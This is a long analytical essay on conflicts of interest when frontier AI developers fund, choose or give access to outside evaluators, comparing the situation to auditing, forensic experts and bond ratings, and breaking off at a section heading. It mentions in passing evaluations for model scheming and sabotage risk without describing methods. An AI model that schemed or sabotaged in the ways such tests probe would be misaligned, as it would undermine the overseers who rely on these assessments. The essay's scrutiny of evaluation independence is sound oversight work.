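# Conflicts of interest when AI developers fund the forecasts of their own risks

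## Who assesses AI risk and who pays for it

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also produce or support much of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own systems before release, publish reports on the risks, and invite outsiders to check part of the work. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois statute, SB 315, both refer to third-party evaluations, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. A developer earns money when its models go on sale, so it has a stake in what the evidence shows. People in auditing, medicine and the bond market have long asked whether such a stake biases the evidence and what arrangement would prevent that.

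Outside assessors are people or organisations that evaluate a developer's models, review its claims about risk or audit its practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private groups, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a small number of government agencies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. Only a few developers take part in these assessments, and they do so voluntarily.

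### The documents

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing, when the result is relevant to harm. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do on a computer without supervision, published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. METR carried out the evaluation in partnership with Anthropic. UK AISI describes such tests as a snapshot of one system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

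Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the card for OpenAI's o1 model included tests by Apollo Research for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) and tests by METR of how well the model worked on its own and on AI research tasks. Readers of the card therefore get the outside assessors' findings from a document that the developer wrote.

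In a risk report, the developer goes further than in a system card and argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic wrote one in the summer of 2025 on sabotage risk from its own models, and METR published an outside review that October.

The remaining kind of document is the capability forecast, a dated or probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do. Much of the data behind these forecasts comes from the same assessors. METR's *Why donate?* reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. Extending that trend turns the measurement into a forecast. If the pace continues, an agent that can finish a one-hour task today could finish an eight-hour task in 21 months. METR calls this research central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects, so who funds METR matters for the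 forecasts as well as the tests.

### Conflict of interest and funding bias

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, set it out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, and the US Institute of Medicine adopted much the same wording in a 2009 report. A professional has a primary interest, such as a patient's health or a study's validity, and secondary interests, such as income or reputation. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself, as a doctor's income is. Thompson concentrated on money because regulators can count it more easily than ambition or friendship.

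An AI assessor's primary interest is an accurate account of risk. The secondary interests include the fee, the hope of another contract, early access to the next model, shares in the developer, and loyalty to former colleagues who work there. Some are unrelated to income. For example, an organisation founded out of fear of AI may find it awkward to publish a reassuring result.

The definition is based on the risk of compromised judgement, so a conflict exists whether or not anyone's judgement is affected. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) likewise counts money or another personal stake as a conflict as soon as it has "the potential to compromise" a researcher's judgement. An honest assessor of AI risk can therefore still have a conflict, and critics need evidence beyond the conflict itself to show that the assessor is biased.

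Showing that funding biased an assessment requires more evidence than showing who paid for it. Funding bias is a systematic difference in findings that the source of the money causes. If two equally good teams tested the same model, one paid by the developer and one by a government, their results would differ a little by chance. Researchers would therefore need many such pairs, not a single report, to detect funding bias. It would appear as a lean in one direction that remained after they had ruled out other explanations, such as developers commissioning easier questions or giving their own contractors better access.

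### How much of the work is in-house

AI developers run most of the published evaluations of their models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping from 2026, identifies who ran each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and who funds that evaluator. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outside nonprofits, companies and government bodies together ran the other 166 or so.

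The pool of outside evaluators is also small. The same evaluators appear on the model cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports these evaluators, and the funding is more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated at random.

These numbers have limits, and the mapping is preliminary, according to its subtitle. The count comes from system cards, so it omits tests that a developer ran but left out of its card, as well as outside tests that no card cites. It also gives an afternoon's run of a standard question set the same weight as a two-month investigation. The funding links include only those that evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed support from developers would add links between evaluators and the companies they assess, so the visible links are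 probably a minimum.

The 68% does not measure bias either. A developer has good reasons to test its own model, because its staff have the model first, can see inside it, and know how they trained it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that companies that assess their own models have a conflict of interest, but that evaluations also require information and skill that outsiders may lack. It lists four ways to get an evaluation made: government development, government work with contractors, grants to third parties, and development by the company itself. The mapping suggests that development by the company dominates in practice.

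### Paid contracts

When a developer uses an outside assessor, the simplest arrangement is to pay a fee. Under this model, called issuer-pays, the party that receives the rating chooses and pays the rater. The name comes from the bond market, where the company or government that issues a bond hires the agency that rates it.

Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for scheming, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in older and larger industries. It says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Outside its contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation, and Apollo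 turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo has since left its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. When it announced the change in January 2026, it said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led a first round of investment, and nine other investors joined. The money is for a separate product arm that is building software to monitor AI coding agents. To protect its original purpose, Apollo reserved two seats on a planned six-member board for "mission directors" who are independent of both the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI.

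The product arm creates a financial interest that the earlier rules do not clearly cover. Apollo intends to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, including some of the developers whose models it tests. A developer could then buy both assessments and software from Apollo, whose ban covers grants and investments but not sales. This is a well-known problem in financial auditing, where an accounting firm that also sells consulting to a company it audits could lose that business as well as the audit fee if its findings are unwelcome.

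An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to independently audit their compliance, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. This is close to an issuer-pays model because the audited company hires its own auditor.

A developer can also choose its assessors when it pays them nothing. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, who work inside the developer for a period with access to internal systems or staff. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for its six-week assessment. But according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the individual staff members Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

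### Free access and computing credits

In-kind support is help other than money, such as free use of a model, computing credits or staff time. The clearest case is METR, which accepts no funding from AI companies and no compensation for its evaluations, but does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text, often pieces of words, that developers use to measure and charge for the use of a model. METR uses the free tokens for evaluations and for its research and engineering in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies that have supplied access and tokens.

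Access matters more to an assessor than a discount would to an ordinary business, because an assessor without it has little to assess. METR lists fifteen reports on its model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve are labeled "partnership". The other three had no company involvement, and all concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and run, from DeepSeek and in one case also Qwen. METR says it occasionally evaluates other models after release without the developer, but it needs the developer's consent to evaluate an American model before release.

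In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) rate such support by whether the provider can withdraw it at its own discretion. They code a philanthropic grant as full control, since the evaluator controls the money for the funded period, and a provider's credits as only partial control. They applied the scheme to twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing and model access they relied on never reached more than partial independence.

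Adan and colleagues define independence as an evaluator's capacity to choose targets without approval, publish without restriction and continue its work across model releases. An evaluator that relies on credits that a provider can withdraw will tend to score badly on this measure almost by definition. The study is good evidence about who could stop an evaluation, but not about whether any provider's credits altered a result.

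Developers also provide in-kind help in arrangements that involve no fee. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. It would be odd to expect a nonprofit to pay to run OpenAI's own models on OpenAI's premises, and few people would consider this support a bribe. The nonprofit's dependence comes from needing OpenAI to invite it again.

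### Gifts from employees, and shares

Developers' staff have become rich, and some of them give to AI safety organisations. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, gifts from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, and gifts from OpenAI employees made up another 6%. All of these gifts were unrestricted and came from the donors' own money. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, and as of November 3, 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if they are disclosed.

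Together, these gifts made up 38% of a year's income, and they came from people who worked at two of the companies an assessor would most want to examine. The figures are totals, so they do not show whether the money came from one very large donor or fifty small ones, which matters because an organisation can disregard the displeasure of one donor in fifty. A "developer employee" is someone a developer employed at the time of the gift, so the count excludes a donor who left Anthropic a month earlier and kept their shares. Still, few assessors publish anything so exact, and critics can make these points only because Transluce disclosed the numbers.

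The larger share of the funding comes from Anthropic employees, while the first embedded assessment is of OpenAI. Transluce's policy covers this case. When Transluce publishes findings on a system, it discloses funding from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, and those competitors' employees.

METR used to be open to donations from individual employees of AI labs. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing this openness and its free model access as examples. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, she mentioned some limits on the donations, such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of METR's funding. METR now says that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

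Three organisations that do similar work have different rules about what they accept from AI companies and their employees. METR refuses money from both but accepts the companies' tokens. Apollo wants a market-rate fee and refuses gifts from the companies it tests. Transluce welcomes gifts from employees and publishes the percentages. METR and Apollo disagree about what compromises an assessor. METR sees a danger in taking any money from a company, while Apollo considers an agreed price for agreed work acceptable and is suspicious of open-ended favours.

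Ownership is the closest financial tie between an assessor and a developer, and Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire. Goodfire builds tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Its announcement of an early funding round, *Announcing our 50M Series A*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing the investment as a bet on interpretability. Goodfire is now also an embedded assessor at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

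Goodfire has a conflict of interest under any reading of the definition, but the conflict alone does not show which way any bias would run. A part-owner that competes with OpenAI might welcome bad news about it, while a firm that wants OpenAI as a customer, or might yet sell itself to OpenAI, would prefer good news. The stakes are somewhat lower because Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz, who gives no payment terms, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If so, what is odd is mostly the label "independent assessor".

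### Pooled funds, foundations and governments

Developers can also pool their money so that no assessor depends on one company. In the example so far, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a small AI Safety Fund with $10 million for research. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* objects that companies have an incentive to favour risk-reducing measures that also help them financially, which would apply to a pool as much as to a single firm. The ARM Fund competes for the same role, since it raises money for AI safety research outside industry. Its argument is still reasonable, because pooling weakens an assessor's tie to each company but leaves its tie to the industry in place.

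Philanthropy provides much of the rest of the funding. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project (a TED funding initiative), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. Before its conversion, Apollo received a general grant of $2,178,700 recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Among forecasters, Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a $22.7 million grant from the same funder in October 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* acknowledges that donors have helped fill a gap, but calls their support unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

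Some governments, including those of Britain and the United States, run their own assessors. Governments also pay private ones. UK AISI supports METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. Public funding avoids payment by the developer but does not remove every secondary interest. A government may want its domestic AI industry to grow, and a public agency may still need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

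### Staff who move

People carry interests with them when they change jobs. Barnes, who came to METR from OpenAI, later wrote of having signed a general release on leaving. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to speak ill of OpenAI. Barnes had assumed that a strict reading was too absurd to be intended, and more recent legal advice suggested that the agreement was unlikely to hold up. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not enforce such clauses against former staff. Barnes also sold all of the OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. Selling shares ends the financial interest but does not remove personal ties or habits of thought formed at the company.

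People have also moved between assessors and funders. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the career of Page Hedley, who heads the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre that receives money from the effective altruism movement, AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, and a co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, and many of its donors prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

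Much of this has an innocent explanation. Very few people know how to search a training run for signs of deception, and most of them could have learned it only at a developer. An assessor that barred everyone who had worked at one would have fewer conflicts of interest but would be worse at the job. The published conflict rules reflect this trade-off. Apollo and Transluce both recuse staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, and Transluce also recuses anyone who still works for that company, but neither treats past employment as disqualifying in itself.

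### Whether a charity in the middle cuts the tie

Bak-Coleman published this account on November 28, 2026, in response to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The letter urged AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators, but Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members qualify.

Bak-Coleman argues that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which set up or support organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators. Staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The question is whether having a charity between the investor and the evaluator removes the investor's influence. In Bak-Coleman's analogy, investors in BP and Shell fund a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which pays for a watchdog called "Cleaner Futures", and hardly anyone would accept the watchdog's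 word.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's own standard, under which METR asks its staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The standard covers the appearance of influence as well as actual influence, because public oversight has to be believable as well as honest. Bak-Coleman anticipates the replies that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold their shares. The standard lets Bak-Coleman set both aside, because they concern individuals and the complaint is about the structure.

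Assessors had addressed this concern in writing before the post appeared. Transluce's policy, last updated on November 3, says that it accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control over its output or put any area of inquiry off limits. The employees' gifts came without restrictions. On this view, a donor who cannot choose the question, see the draft or block the result has no way to influence the work, whatever the donor's shares are worth.

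The reply is right only about the current gift. An unrestricted donation gives the donor no say over this year's report, but the donor doesn't have to give again. An organisation that got 38% of its income from developers' employees in 2025 has to consider whether that income will continue in 2027. Routing the money through a charity helps, because a foundation with many grantees and its own staff is less likely than an investor to react to one finding. It helps less when a few foundations fund most of the field, as *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found they do.

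Bak-Coleman's case is weaker on what the interest is. An oil company's shareholders want to hear that oil is safe, whereas donors to AI safety groups often give because they believe that AI is dangerous. Some of these donors also own shares that would lose value if regulators agreed. Their grantees might feel pressure to raise alarm, to reassure, or to say whatever keeps the subject important. The post maps links between people and organisations in a chart that Bak-Coleman calls incomplete and built with extensive help from AI. It makes a fair case for a conflict of interest under the definition from medicine, but it does not prove funding bias because it does not compare the findings of closely connected assessors with those of distant ones.

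## How a payer can change a finding without falsifying it

A payer seldom has to forge a result to bias a finding. Assessing an AI model involves many decisions that have more than one defensible answer. If most of them are made in the payer's favor, the conclusion will favor the payer too, even though every number in the report is true.

### From hiring to publication

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and wants an outside opinion on whether it could help an amateur break into a company's computer network. The developer hopes the answer is no.

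The developer starts by choosing the assessor. Of two equally competent firms, one may have tended to conclude that fears about hacking are exaggerated, and the other that they are justified. Hiring the first firm makes a reassuring report more likely without anyone there having to change their mind.

Assessors also choose whom they will work for. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists, who evaluate defendants for the courts, about their willingness to work on death penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, and none would work only for the prosecution. Support for the death penalty averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale among those eighteen, against 3.3 among the 140 who would work for either side. Some defence experts may therefore have been sympathetic to the defence before it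 hired them. AI researchers who consider a developer reckless may likewise turn down its contracts, which leaves the developer to choose from researchers who view it more favourably.

Next, the developer chooses the question. A study may truthfully find that the model cannot break into the network alone, when a study of how much the model helps an amateur might have truthfully found something alarming. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own tests from those in which outsiders apply their own methods. An assessor hired only to rerun the developer's tests can confirm every score without considering whether the tests covered the right skill.

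The developer also controls what the assessor can access and for how long. In the hacking example, it gives the assessor two weeks with a version that refuses most hacking requests. The assessor truthfully reports that the refusals held, but a criminal would have months to try to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge what is meaningful.

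An assessor with too little access has no good way to score what it couldn't see. According to Buck, a Redwood Research researcher who posts under that name on LessWrong, a developer with bad news gains by hiding it if the assessor makes its best guess. But if the assessor assumes the worst, the developer can tell people that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard, once rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the scorecard less credible.

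The result also depends on how hard the assessor tries to draw out the model's abilities by rewording instructions, supplying tools and allowing more attempts. If the model gets into the test network on 10% of attempts, an assessor who allows one attempt per test will report a success rate of about 10%. An assessor who allows ten will report about 65%, provided the attempts are independent. Both rates are correct, but the lower one takes less work to measure.

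Someone then has to decide what level of risk is worrying. Suppose 30% of amateurs get in without the model and 45% get in with it, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model gives "significant" help. Deciding whether 15 percentage points is significant takes judgement. If people make that judgement after seeing the result, they know which answer will delay the release.

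A report can describe the same result accurately in different ways. If the success rate rises from 30% to 45%, the report can say that "success rose by 15 points" or that "success rose by half," and its summary can mention "some uplift."

Before publication, the developer may use a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information. Suppose the assessor found a trick that switched off the model's safeguards in twenty minutes. The developer deletes the description so that criminals can't copy the trick, which also removes the detail that it took twenty minutes. Readers learn only that the assessor found a weakness. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for publishing a conclusion that relies on facts the report leaves out. This lets an assessor use confidential information, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

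The prospect of future work can affect every decision an assessor makes. For example, an evaluator who hopes to test the developer's next model may be less inclined to try one more attack before going home. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) write that clients become more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. They acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire makes audits worse.

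Even small effects can add up to a large one. If the other seven choices (assessor, question, access, effort, threshold, wording and redaction) each lowered the apparent risk by 5%, together they would lower it by about 30%.

### Shopping among honest assessors

A developer can also get a flattering result from unbiased assessors by obtaining several reports and using the most favorable one. Suppose a model's true risk score is 50 and three assessors measure it independently, with errors that average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the three scores will average about 41.5, because the expected minimum of three such scores is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean.

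Suppose a score below 45 allows the developer to release the model. A single report has a 31% chance of falling below that line. With three reports, the chance that all of them score 45 or higher is 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or 33%, so the chance that at least one falls below 45 is 67%. The developer has more than doubled its chance of passing a model that should fail. If it had to publish the average of all three scores, that chance would drop to 19%. Commissioning extra reports therefore makes the assessment less reliable for a reader who sees only the lowest score, even though the full set is more reliable than a single report.

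A developer could shop for a forecast before any reports are written by talking to several assessors and hiring the least worried. Something like this happened in the bond market. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledging in 2008 that there was a lot of rating shopping. Clarkson added that market participants did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

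Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, explain why the problem gets worse when the product is hard to assess. In their model, the seller of an asset can look at several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. For a simple asset the ratings are nearly the same, so the seller gains little by shopping. For a complex asset, honest raters disagree more, and the best rating may be well above the average. The AI example shows the same effect when only the standard deviation changes:

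| Standard deviation of the scores | Average of the lowest of three | Chance that a single report is below 45 | Chance that at least one of three is below 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.3 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 10 | 41.5 | 31% | 67% |
| 20 | 33.1 | 40% | 79% |

Bond issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, yet the upward bias in those ratings appeared only shortly before the 2008 crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the incentive to shop for favorable ratings took effect only when assets became complex enough, so the bias could appear without raters becoming less honest.

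General-purpose AI models are very hard to assess, and the Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare. This makes it worthwhile for a developer to shop for a favorable assessor. But there are few assessors to choose from, and those who use the same question sets will tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores will differ less than independent scores would. Developers also run most of the published tests themselves, and a company can pick the most favorable of its own results without telling anyone.

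### When a flattering report pays

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that the raters are honest. Bolton and colleagues let them inflate a rating and ask when they would. In their model, the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. An inflated one earns the fee but puts the agency's reputation at risk. A flattering report therefore pays when

immediate gain > chance of exposure × value of future business.

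In the model, an agency is exposed only if its private doubts are correct and the investment then defaults. Suppose an AI assessor privately concludes that a system is dangerous, and that such conclusions are right 80% of the time. If 10% of dangerous systems cause a visible incident, the chance of exposure is 8%. If exposure would lose the assessor $5 million in future business, the expected loss is $400,000. An assessor who cares only about money would then write a flattering report that brings in $500,000. If 15% of dangerous systems caused an incident, the expected loss would be $600,000, and an honest report would be more profitable.

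In the model, investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, but after an AI incident, people might not be able to tell whether the assessor had hidden a danger or made a reasonable mistake. If they could tell only half the time, the $600,000 would fall to $300,000 and flattery would be profitable again.

Bolton and colleagues find that a credit rating agency is more prone to inflate the ratings of a large or repeat issuer because more revenue depends on that issuer. Frontier AI developers are so few that nearly every one is a large repeat client for the assessors it hires.

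Paying in advance, whatever the result, removes the reason to inflate in this model. Apollo Research's refusal of fees that depend on the outcome follows the same logic. But a developer that pays a flat fee for this year's report can still choose who gets next year's contract, and it can leave an unfavorable report unpublished. An agency that has already been paid may also work less hard to be accurate.

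Competition between raters can make a misleading rating more likely when the customer is the issuer rather than a reader looking for the rater with the best record. Suppose that raters are honest and that each is independently right 80% of the time. A bad product then has a 20% chance of a good rating from one rater, and a 36% chance of at least one good rating from two. The issuer can publish only the good one. Sophisticated investors will wonder about the missing rating, but trusting investors will take the published one at face value.

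On these grounds, Bolton and colleagues prove that a single honest agency serves the market better than two honest agencies do. If agencies inflate their ratings, one is as bad as two, and the market would be better off with no ratings. Competition helps only when it keeps two agencies honest where a single one would have inflated, which it may do by lowering the fee an agency can charge for a good rating. This requires that few investors are trusting and that the second rating adds little information.

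The proof depends on having enough trusting investors, because issuers gain nothing from shopping if everyone is sophisticated. A busy official who reads only the conclusion of a system card is much like a trusting investor. The harm also depends on the issuer's freedom to hide a rating. In the model, if issuers had to buy a rating from both agencies, the agencies would have no reason to inflate and investors would benefit from the second opinion. Adding more AI assessors would therefore help if developers had to publish every report, but could do harm if they didn't.

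### Bias without intent

In these models the assessor knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Moore and colleagues think this is wrong about most professionals. They describe a process they call moral seduction, in which pressures build up gradually and people slant their conclusions without noticing. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more critically. An AI evaluator might spend a day looking for a software error behind an alarming score but accept a reassuring one at once. Each check is good practice, but checking only the alarming scores biases the result.

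The slant can also grow from year to year. In their example, an auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. For the same reason, an assessor who accepted a weak safeguard in one model could accept it again when the developer reuses it in a stronger one.

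*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments depended on who they were told had hired them. The study gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases that the rules did not settle. Half read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The auditors had no real client or fee, and they had reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron.

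In another experiment in the same paper, 112 volunteers negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million, although they had nothing to gain from a slanted estimate and stood to lose the bonus. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

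Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of the outcome, and some the chance of future business. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. With only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, having a side was enough to bias the advisers' estimates, even without a financial reward.

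Daniel Murrie and colleagues found a similar effect among experienced professionals who believed the work was real. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the risk posed by offenders. All the experts received the same files, but some believed the prosecution had hired them and others believed the defence had. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations on one measure, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Murrie pointed out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not all the experts showed the bias.

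*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that the effect was clearer on the less standardised of the two scoring tools. If that carries over to AI, a developer's influence should show up more in a judgement about whether a model is scheming than in a count of solved tasks.

In their own study, Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people with training in credibility assessment to evaluate an allegation of child sexual abuse for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. The final credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but people working for the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than people on the prosecution side did. Half of the participants used a structured method for comparing explanations, which didn't significantly reduce this difference. A payer may therefore affect a report's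 emphasis even when its conclusion stays the same. That would matter for AI, where readers often want to know what a test found as well as whether the model passed.

### Whether norms and reputation are enough

The obvious objection is that professionals have codes of ethics and reputations to protect. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) sets out the standard version of this argument for auditors and similar firms. They build a reputation across many clients, and that reputation is worth more than anything they could gain by helping one client mislead the public. The argument is strongest when the client can't go ahead without the firm's approval, because the firm can then stop the client by refusing.

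Langenbucher also lists conditions under which the argument fails, and several of them fit AI. One client's fees can matter more to a firm than its reputation, which is a real danger when there are so few developers. Outsiders may not notice the firm's errors, because if an assessor puts the chance of a disaster at 1% when it is really 5%, the disaster will probably not happen. Most AI assessments are also voluntary, so a developer can usually release a model without one.

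The firm's interest in its reputation can also differ from an employee's interest in their career. Moore and colleagues note in the 2006 article that an individual auditor's career may depend on keeping one client happy even if the firm could afford to lose that client. The penalty for a bad audit is uncertain and may be years away, while the client's displeasure is immediate.

Codes of ethics have a similar weakness. They deter conduct that people recognise as wrong, and most of the experts in Murrie's study presumably thought they were being objective. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission considered tighter rules for auditors in 2000, Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the accountants' professional body, testified: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He was probably sincere, but people can't detect an unconscious bias by looking inward.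 Arthur Andersen even had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

The objection still has some force. AI assessors such as METR answer to donors and fellow researchers who worry about AI and would be quick to punish an assessor that went easy on a developer. Bond raters had no comparable audience. Despite the auditing scandals, researchers also disagree about whether high consulting fees made auditors more lenient, and one critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Norms and reputation probably prevent most outright lying, but they do much less to keep funding from influencing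 which question an assessor chooses or whether it tests for an extra afternoon, because neither requires anyone to lie.

### What remains when no fee is paid

An assessor that refuses payment removes the fee from the reputation condition, but the developer can still decide whom to invite, what they may look at, how long they have and what they may publish. The developer can also still shop around for a favorable assessor, which costs less if the assessors work for free.

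A developer can also influence an unpaid assessor's own judgements, because the assessor may want to be invited back. If the assessor needs early access to new models for half of its research, a gentle report helps protect that half. How much this matters depends on what else the assessor can do. Buck says that Redwood Research does not depend much on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them.

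Concern about harming others can put pressure on an assessor, even one with nothing to gain personally. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* describes eighty experienced auditors who, in a hypothetical scenario, were reluctant to warn investors about a struggling client because they feared the warning itself would bankrupt it. An unpaid AI assessor could have similar qualms about a report that might embarrass a safety team it has worked with for six weeks.

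Refusing a developer's fee protects a finding most when the assessor can also test the model without the developer's permission. When METR tested open-weight Chinese models, the developers couldn't pick the assessor, limit the testing time or edit the report. Such an assessor still has to decide how hard to push the model and how to describe the results, and may still have donors to please.

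## What happened when bond issuers paid for credit ratings

Investors paid credit rating agencies at first. Bond issuers began paying them in the 1970s, so researchers can check whether ratings became more lenient after the switch.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P and Fitch grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D for a borrower in default, and Moody's uses a similar scale. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A- to A. Bonds rated BBB- or above count as investment grade, and some pension funds and insurers aren't allowed to hold anything lower. A better rating lets an issuer borrow at a lower interest rate, even if the bond doesn't deserve that rating.

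John Moody introduced the first bond ratings in 1909, in a book that anyone could buy. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they moved bond yields even though no rule required investors to use them. But investors who hadn't bought the book could get the ratings from those who had. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that agencies began charging issuers at about the time photocopying became cheap. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave ratings legal force by using them to set how much capital securities dealers had to hold, and it created a category of recognised agencies for the purpose, according to Financial History (2015).

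### S&P starts charging issuers

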